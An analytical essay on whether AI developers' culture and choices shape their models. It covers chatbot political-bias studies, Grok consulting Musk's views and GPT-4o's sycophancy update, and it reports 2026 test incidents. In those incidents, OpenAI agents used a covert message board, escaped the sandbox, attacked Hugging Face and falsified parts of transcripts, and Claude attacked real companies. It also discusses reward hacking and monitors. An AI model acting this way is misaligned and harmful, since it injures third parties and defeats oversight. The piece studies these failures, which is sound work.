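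Their choice of cases is a more serious problem. All three ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues say they chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often those mechanisms lead to failure. But they argue that AI developers may be "structurally predisposed to drift toward failure", which is a claim about how often failure happens. Disasters alone can't establish that, just as NASA and Thiokol saw no pattern in the temperatures when they left out the flights without damage.

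Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered: oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as a sign that the process is general, and it may well be. But these industries have very different safety records, so we can't infer much about an AI company's risk of disaster from finding the process there.

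Barkett and colleagues also argue that AI companies are worse off because mechanisms that appeared singly in the historical cases now appear together. The Commission's evidence doesn't support that contrast. Before *Challenger*, NASA had a schedule to keep, it counted past flights as proof of safety, and its top officials never heard about the launch constraint. Barkett and colleagues also note that NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. *Challenger* thus had all four mechanisms, and they appear separate only because Barkett and colleagues use each case to illustrate a different one.

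The analogy with AI is weakest where it depends on a standard. The booster's design allowed for no burning, so inspectors could measure every departure from it in fractions of a millimetre. Nobody has an equivalent specification for how an AI model should behave. Barkett and colleagues recognise this and argue that it makes matters worse, because practices that would look deviant in a mature industry become the norm. That may be true, but Vaughan was describing the gradual abandonment of standards that the AI industry hasn't yet set. The remedy would also differ, because AI developers would have to agree on a limit before anyone could enforce it, whereas NASA already had one.

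They acknowledge that their evidence, which includes the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, is consistent with their theory but doesn't prove it. They propose testing the theory against successive versions of the companies' published safety policies. If the companies are learning, changes to the policies should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive.

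This is a better test than another disaster study because it includes companies that haven't had a catastrophe, but it will be hard to score. Suppose a developer drops a safety test, saying it has found the test useless, in the same month that a rival releases a stronger model. One researcher might record that as learning and another as a response to competition. To tell which it was, they would need to know what the developer's engineers thought of the test before the rival's release. The Commission could get that kind of record from Thiokol only after the accident.

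## Chatbots: how far a model's answers reflect its developer

Outsiders rarely learn what an AI developer's engineers thought before a release, but anyone can question the finished chatbot. If a developer's values shape its product, chatbots from different companies should answer the same question differently. Researchers who asked chatbots about political figures found that the answers did differ, at least to some extent, but those who asked for metaphors and slogans found that chatbots from rival companies often give much the same answer.

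### Where a developer's choices enter

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how writing is likely to continue. The developer must first choose that text. Suppose a user asks about Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets of the US National Security Agency in 2013. Russian and American newspapers describe him differently, so the answer will depend partly on how much of each the developer included.

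But people other than the developer decide what the training texts contain. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies that governments that control the media already influence chatbots' answers through the training data.

Next, the developer trains the model to behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. The model then answers many prompts, several "reward signals" score the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. OpenAI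 has to decide which signals to use and how much each counts.

Many developers also pay people to rate answers according to instructions. If the instructions favour balance, a cautious account of Snowden will score higher than a passionate one. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the raters. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared six reward models with groups of 25 people who rated the same answers. The reward models matched people's ratings less well when the people disagreed or thought the answers about equally good. Training can therefore push a chatbot towards one style of answer even where people have no shared preference for it.

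Two more choices come after training. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The developer can change these instructions within hours, without retraining the model. Somebody also has to decide whether to release the model, and which test results are bad enough to stop the release.

### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

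*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) looks for the combined effect of these choices. Many earlier researchers had given chatbots political questionnaires. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) argues that these tests have their own biases and that choosing from fixed answers is unlike normal use.

Buyl and colleagues used a less direct method. They asked 19 models to "tell me about" each of 3,991 people, in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages the model supported. They then started a new conversation with the same model, showed it the description, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model had to choose one of five answers, which the researchers scored from 0 for "very negative" to 1 for "very positive", in steps of 0.25. In the paper's example, Claude, Anthropic's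 chatbot, described Edward Snowden and then rated the description "neutral".

To find patterns across so many people, the researchers used GPT-4 to tag each person based on their Wikipedia summary. The 61 tags included support for human rights and opposition to the European Union. The researchers then averaged the scores of everyone with the same tag for each combination of model and language.

| Comparison | What differed | Who came out relatively well |
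|---|---|---|
| All models, grouped by language | Mainly the language | In English, French and Spanish, advocates of human rights, equality and the environment; in Russian, critics of the West |
| US models in English and Chinese models in Chinese | Developer, country and language | In the US models, Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists; in the Chinese models, mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders |
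| US models in English | Developer | In Google's Gemini, people associated with inclusion and sustainability; in xAI's Grok, people associated with national sovereignty and central authority |
| Chinese models in Chinese | Developer | In Alibaba's Qwen, people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups; in Baidu's model, people associated with economic strategy and central planning |

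The size of these differences is hard to judge because models may use the five-point scale differently, and answers in Arabic and Chinese were more positive overall. Buyl and colleagues therefore concentrate on which differences were the most extreme. They also looked for the directions in which the 61 averages varied most. One axis, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. A second, from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world, accounted for 11.3%. Neither figure separates the effect of the developer from the effect of the language.

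The effects of the model and the language are difficult to separate because most models from a region work best in its main language. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English. Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Grok and Qwen could answer in all six languages, so the researchers could have used them to compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the language. But Qwen is the only Chinese model among them, and one model can't represent a country's developers.

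Much of the language effect probably comes from the training texts. *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, an older study of 250,000 politicians in seven languages, examined pre-trained models that developers hadn't yet turned into assistants, and the attitudes in their output already depended heavily on the language. Waight and colleagues' finding about state media also gives a reason why Chinese or Russian text would favour some leaders, whichever developer trains a model on it.

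The last two rows of the table are therefore the best evidence that developers matter, since both have the same country and language. The difference between Alibaba and Baidu may come from incentives more than from beliefs. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for the Chinese market, while Alibaba may have wanted to beat Western models in international rankings.

The American results support the study's title less clearly. Gemini and Grok were far apart, as the reputations of Google and of Elon Musk, who owns xAI, would suggest. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini, which few people would have guessed from those companies' reputations. The method may exaggerate this similarity. Buyl and colleagues compared each American model with all the others together, so one unusual model, such as Gemini, would make the rest seem to lean the same way.

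The researchers also didn't measure what anyone at these companies believed. "Creators" in the title refers to companies and countries, and the researchers say they didn't try to identify what caused the differences. Most of the companies had only one model in the study, so a difference between two companies could also be due to the particular model versions tested.

The study may also have understated developers' influence, because the researchers discarded answers that were wrong, evasive or impossible to score. When they asked GigaChat, made by the Russian bank Sberbank, to rate a description of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, it replied that it wanted to change the subject. YandexGPT answered a question about Hunter Biden, the son of the US president at the time, with a link to a search page. A refusal to discuss a particular politician is probably a better sign of a developer's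 decision than a slightly warmer description, but refusals didn't count towards the averages.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, showed the influence of its owner, Elon Musk, more obviously. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views. TechCrunch got similar results on other controversial topics. Grok's written reasoning, which users could read, included the phrase "searching for Elon Musk views".

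Grok 4's system prompt contained no instruction to search for Musk's views, as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reported. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it also had the information that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

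If this is right, the behaviour depended on two things. The model treated its maker's opinions as a substitute for its own, which is a technical fault that any developer's model might have. The maker had also published opinions on everything from abortion to immigration. A model with the same fault from a company whose owner never discussed politics would have searched for the owner's views and found none.

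xAI's explanation leaves open why the model made that inference in the first place. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering* (2025) describes Musk's deliberate efforts to turn Grok into a challenger of what he considers "woke" orthodoxy in the technology industry. Grok may have learned from its training, or from the many articles about those efforts, that its answers were supposed to agree with Musk's. Outsiders can't check this. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe how they tested a model, according to MarketBeat's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*.

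xAI responded with technical changes. By 13 July, it had added to the system prompt that Grok should not form preferences from its developers' public statements, because this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". Two days later, xAI announced further changes, including a line that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", as Willison noted. A few sentences were thus enough to counteract the behaviour, at least for a time, while xAI's owner and staff stayed the same. The Decoder also quotes xAI as writing that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works", so the company evidently didn't regard the new instructions as a complete solution.

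### GPT-4o and the update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency to please that researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's later account is unusually useful because it covers both the training and the decision to release the update.

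The technical cause was a change in the reward signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It had also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

An invented example shows how a small change in weights could do this. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.5 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

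- candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

Training favours the candid answer as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, it favours flattery, even though nobody at the company decided that it should.

The organisational cause was how OpenAI weighed the evidence before releasing the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release checks included no test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well. People with doubts they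 couldn't quantify had also faced colleagues with numbers on the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

Those numbers were less independent of the training than they seemed. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which of two answers users preferred. If users approve of flattery, adding their approval to the training signal will make the model flatter them more, and a trial that measures approval will record the change as an improvement. The testers' impressions were among the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on what users liked.

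OpenAI could have fixed either cause without fixing the other. If it had kept the old reward signals, its weak release checks would probably have done no harm on this occasion. A sycophancy test that could block a release would have limited the damage from the bad reward signals to some wasted training. Removing the thumbs-up signal prevents one kind of fault, but a better release process might also catch faults with other technical causes.

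OpenAI promised changes of both kinds. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company said it would adjust its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. In the longer account, OpenAI said it would also change how it approves releases:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the user figures look good.
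- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Testers' impressions carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

The first of these changes the organisation's structure by giving testers' objections a force they lacked before. But culture still determines whether managers use it when the objection is a vague impression and the figures are excellent. Writing a principle down may not be enough. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before April 2025, but OpenAI had no release test that measured whether the model complied.

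Both this account and xAI's come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI wrote it within a week and called its technical explanation an "early assessment".

### When rival models give the same answer

*Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known evidence that developers matter less than these episodes suggest. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers then used an OpenAI program to turn every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Their measure of similarity between two answers with embeddings **a** and **b** was the cosine:

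similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The similarity score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different requests. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of a range of iPhone cases, both models produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

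Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the random pairs are much too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, so they will look alike even if they express different ideas. They therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in the original study scored about the same.

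Some real convergence remains after this correction. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers to the same request passed a threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas did. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what time was compared to in 750 metaphors from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of these metaphors and in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original study's models.

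People might not be more original, since the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most came from chatbots. Time was also among the topics, of the 12 they tried, on which the models' answers varied least.

Jiang and colleagues' other main statistic partly supports the view that a model's answers reflect its developer. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had produced them. The average was about 8. If each model had its own style, all 50 answers would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 models would appear if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so answers still depend on which model wrote them, though less than they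 would if rival models had nothing in common.

The political study and *Artificial Hivemind* conflict less than their titles suggest, because their methods emphasise different things. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each tag before comparing languages or regions, which removes whatever the models have in common. Every model they tested portrayed Nicholas Winton, who rescued children from the Nazis, very positively, but such agreement hardly affects their results. Jiang and colleagues measured overall resemblance, so a difference of a few words about a dissident would barely change their figures. The two studies also used different kinds of request. Developers may have commercial or political reasons to care how a chatbot describes a dissident, but few have any reason to care about its metaphors.

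### Shared faults and where they come from

Models from different companies also share faults that their developers presumably didn't want. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them were sycophantic. They also found that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's April update therefore worsened a tendency already present in chatbots from companies with quite different reputations. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025) describes an audit in which many models reproduced the hostility between "us" and "them" found in human writing, and attributes this to biased training data.

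Competition could explain these shared faults, since every company wants users to like its chatbot, but so could shared technical methods. Even a company with no competitors would probably get some flattery if it trained its model on people's approval. This limits the claim that organisational culture shapes technology more than technical design does. Organisations may explain why GPT-4o became so much more sycophantic in one week, but they are a poor explanation for a fault found across the industry.

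Developers can still influence answers when models converge, because one company's choices can spread to others. Jiang and colleagues say the causes of the resemblance are unclear, but they mention shared sources of data and "synthetic data", meaning text written by other models. OpenAI says its own training includes ideal answers written by existing models. If a company trains its model on answers from a rival's chatbot, it will copy some of the rival's decisions about tone, balance and what to refuse, perhaps without noticing.

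Developers could also reduce some of the sameness without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. Any developer could put such a sentence in its system prompt. Chatbots may resemble each other by default partly because no company has thought it worth making its own different.

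Researchers could estimate how much of the agreement between models comes from data and how much from later training by comparing each company's model before and after it is trained to act as an assistant. If the early versions' answers already agree, the shared texts are probably responsible. If the agreement appears only later, the likelier causes are similar instructions to raters, similar reward signals, or copying from one another's chatbots. Companies seldom publish the early versions of their best models, so for now only they could run this comparison on the chatbots that most people use.

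## The AI agent incidents of 2026: similar failures at different companies

OpenAI ended GPT-4o's flattery within days by restoring an earlier version of the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported a more dangerous failure, in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These companies have different reputations for caution, so the incidents are a rough test of whether a developer's culture affects this kind of failure.

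### What happened during the tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computers to learn what safeguards it needs. In a typical test, an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret text, called a flag. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should keep it from affecting other systems. To measure what their models could do, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran these tests without many of their usual safeguards, which left the sandbox as the main protection.

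OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May, when the company was training several research models. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for each other in an internal service for installing software. By 26 May, one had also reached the internet without permission.

In July, OpenAI ran a difficult set of 898 tests called ExploitGym. Its models had never solved 198 of them, and some were impossible. Agents working on these tests set up a new message board. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face,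 a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the right flags, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The damage was still serious. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face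 had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its model Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. A contractor, Irregular, provided the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

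In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude published harmful code in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. In the last run, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

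| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | First unauthorised internet access on 26 May; attack on Hugging Face from 11 July | April |
| Models | Mainly an internal research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model |
| Scale | About 700 agents in one coordinated attack | Six separate runs, three organisations |
| Cause, according to the company | Misaligned models, safeguards missing from internal tests, and poor handling of early warnings | Test machines that a misunderstanding had left connected to the internet |
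| Time to detection | Eight days from the start of the attack to the alert that led to an investigation | Up to about three months |
| From detection to public disclosure | Two days | One week |

Less is known about Meta's incident. Axios reports that Meta, like Anthropic, said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Decoder reports that METR had also recorded dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Those companies presumably include Google, though the cases may have been less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

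### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board and noticed agents reaching the internet. Axios reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board. The on-call staff decided the test could continue.

On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

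OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Colleagues had already come across the board twice. Similarly, the officials above Lawrence Mulloy hadn't known about the launch constraint on *Challenger*'s boosters. This part of the failure was mostly structural, since the information existed but didn't reach the people who needed it.

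The decision of 27 June was different because the responders knew about the board and judged that it was no reason to stop. It resembles an early step in the normalisation of deviance, though one decision by on-call staff is not enough to show a gradual process.

OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff had studied the incident by then, so the July version might have done worse. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, which could mislead anyone who relied on them.

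Even a perfect monitor depends on how people respond to it, like the smoke detector in Joshua Kroll's example. On 27 June, the test continued despite the alert.

OpenAI has since made clearer rules about who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is therefore on the people who want to continue, unlike at Thiokol on the night before *Challenger*'s launch. This rule might have stopped the June test without changing anyone's beliefs, provided staff had classed the alert as severe.

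IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the episode mainly as a failure of monitoring and governance. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Like the Columbia Board's sentence about culture and foam, this conclusion can't measure how much each failure contributed, because better-behaved agents would not have attacked Hugging Face, and a quicker response would have stopped badly behaved ones.

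Outsiders have checked only the part of this account that covers how the agents behaved, and the evidence about how the staff behaved comes from OpenAI. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it set the scope of their work, which excluded the company's own investigation and its planned reforms. Fortune (2026) also noted that OpenAI asked them to examine a narrow period. Their evidence is therefore partly independent. OpenAI's own report is more credible because it embarrasses the company, but it doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the June test continue or whether a deadline influenced them.

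### What the models contributed

The strongest evidence for a technical explanation comes from a test OpenAI ran afterwards. When it gave its model the ordinary ChatGPT system prompt and surrounding software, the rate at which the model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. The company and the model were the same, so neither can explain the difference.

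If the same factor had applied in July, there would have been about seven attackers instead of 700. They might still have caused a breach, but each would have had far fewer other agents to recruit and learn from. So the effect on a large group could be bigger than the effect on one agent.

OpenAI also found that training had probably made the problem worse. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and some earned rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but found the original, copied it and received a high score. As with GPT-4o's thumbs-up signal, the reward measured something other than what the developers wanted.

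Impossible tests added to the pressure. The 198 tests that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tests that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI now trains models to report a broken task or stop safely, which is a technical remedy for behaviour that the choice of tests had encouraged.

At Anthropic, three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real, but continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its code on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it had identified its target as real, but by then it had already broken in.

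Anthropic warns against reading too much into this comparison, because nobody designed the incidents as an experiment. Each model also faced a different scenario. Opus 4.7's real target had the same name as its fictional one, which probably made it easier for the model to treat the real company as part of the exercise. So although the same company made all three models, the comparison doesn't clearly show that better training matters more than better management.

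### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, headlined "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is too risky to release.

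He mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as concluding that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

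The argument holds even if the company repairs every fault perfectly. Suppose each new generation of models has two kinds of fault that nobody foresaw, and the company discovers each only when it causes an incident. Every generation will then cause two incidents, because repairs only prevent repeats. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad the first incident of each kind can be. In the interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* by Simon (2026), Robinson says that repairing faults after incidents worked well for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world.

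The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this argument. Learning from products in public use didn't cause the incident, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, and customers already had stronger safeguards than the company's own test environments. The broader habit of fixing each problem and carrying on fits much better, because that is what OpenAI did after the crash of 4 July.

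Robinson's second complaint is that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. He wants AI companies to copy the redundancy of those industries. In his example, a tired aircraft mechanic can tick the wrong box without endangering the flight, because other checks will catch the mistake.

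Redundancy can greatly reduce the risk of failure. If three barriers each fail once in 100 times, and fail independently, all three will fail together only once in a million times. During the July tests, OpenAI relied mostly on one barrier, the sandbox, and left out others that it already used for customers.

His third point, quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, is a demand for new science before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's, so that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Robinson told Simon that a model might become better at getting out of a sandbox than people are at keeping it in. Developers would then have to rely on the model wanting to do the right thing. On *The Ezra Klein Show*, he called alignment a science problem, not an engineering problem, because "we don't know how" to solve it.

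Despite the essay's headline, Robinson doesn't believe that a better culture would be enough. It could make a company wait until the science exists, but it couldn't produce that science. He also thinks that stronger incentives for safety must come from outside the companies, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he considered it nearly impossible to change OpenAI from within because the company moved so fast.

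The complaint about culture predates these agents. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2025) quotes his charge that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike mostly described OpenAI putting products before safety, which may come from commercial incentives. Robinson puts more emphasis on shared beliefs, especially the "unimpeded optimism" of people who expect to solve problems as they arise.

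Two such resignations are still a biased sample, because satisfied employees rarely publish essays about why they stay. Robinson also hired a public relations firm, though he says the decision to speak was his own. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* finds him a promising witness because he saw the company from inside without coming from Silicon Valley, but notes that he may have absorbed some of its assumptions. His claim about colleagues is the easiest to check, since OpenAI could weaken it by naming any aviation or nuclear safety specialists it employed.

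### Replies to Robinson

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). According to Voice of Sikkim, a spokesperson added that the company was strengthening the security of its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring.

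Some evidence supports the part of the reported statement about holding back. OpenAI paused some training after the July attack, and on 28 September it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. A company that cared only about launches would not have made these decisions. But both followed an incident or a bad result, which fits Robinson's description of a company that responds to problems after finding them. The statement also does not address his point about expertise.

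An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended iterative deployment more directly, calling it "a massive success". Roon argued that if further scaling is too dangerous, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. Anthropic's review supports part of this argument, because Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one.

However, treating every failure as a useful lesson means that no failure can count against the method. OpenAI could also have learned this lesson from smaller failures, because its staff saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet more than six weeks before the attack. Trial and error is supposed to make use of early failures like these. The attack is therefore evidence both against the method and that OpenAI carried it out badly.

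Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, accepts that developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. But he objects to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up the release and not the learning, and he regrets helping to spread a term that gave people an excuse to be sloppy. In March 2025, he had criticised an OpenAI post about safety for favouring release unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

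Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, agreed with much of Robinson's essay. He called it "substantial and correct" to say that AI safety hasn't adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. But he thinks that organisational practices that worked a year earlier have become inadequate because the models changed, and that every developer has to improve. The weak release checks behind GPT-4o's flattery suggest that the problem is older than that.

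Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, believes Robinson's remedy doesn't go far enough. He agrees that OpenAI's safety culture is broken, and doubts that any rules can work without a strong safety culture, because determined people can get round them. But he thinks the culture of a good airline or power station would also fail against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks Robinson is asking for what developers needed six months earlier.

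Nobody can test that claim directly, because no such system exists. The July attack supports a milder version of it. The one-in-a-million figure for three barriers holds only if they fail independently. OpenAI's agents searched for further weaknesses after finding one, which doesn't happen when a tired mechanic makes a mistake on an aircraft. The secrets they read in OpenAI's systems included credentials for its security monitoring tool. Redundancy is still useful against such agents, but the same number of barriers gives less protection against them than against accidents.

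Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, thinks people are too alarmed about AI. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview by Mounk, he calls human extinction by AI "a made-up risk" popularised by science fiction, and considers it about as worrying as aliens landing tomorrow. The incidents don't show that AI is likely to destroy humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued any goal of its own. But an attack on a real company is a failure even if AI poses no risk of extinction, so Kaplan's objection doesn't answer most of Robinson's complaint about management.

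The choice of remedy depends heavily on whether the danger is inherent in advanced AI or the companies are just reckless and sloppy. Competent management could fix sloppiness, but it could only delay a danger that nobody knows how to remove. Talking Points Memo suggests that the distinction hardly matters for policy, which may be true when deciding whether to regulate the companies at all.

### Why different companies had similar incidents

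In Mounk's interview *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, a journalist, describes how successive AI companies began by promising to be safer than the last. OpenAI's founders wanted to be more responsible than DeepMind, now part of Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. If these differences in attitude had decided the outcome, Anthropic should have avoided the kind of incident OpenAI had.

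The incidents resemble each other partly because the models were similar. Both companies' agents kept looking for ways to finish a task after the intended method had failed, and both treated outside systems as a possible source of answers. This helps explain why an agent with internet access attacked somebody, but not why the agents had that access or why nobody noticed what they were doing with it.

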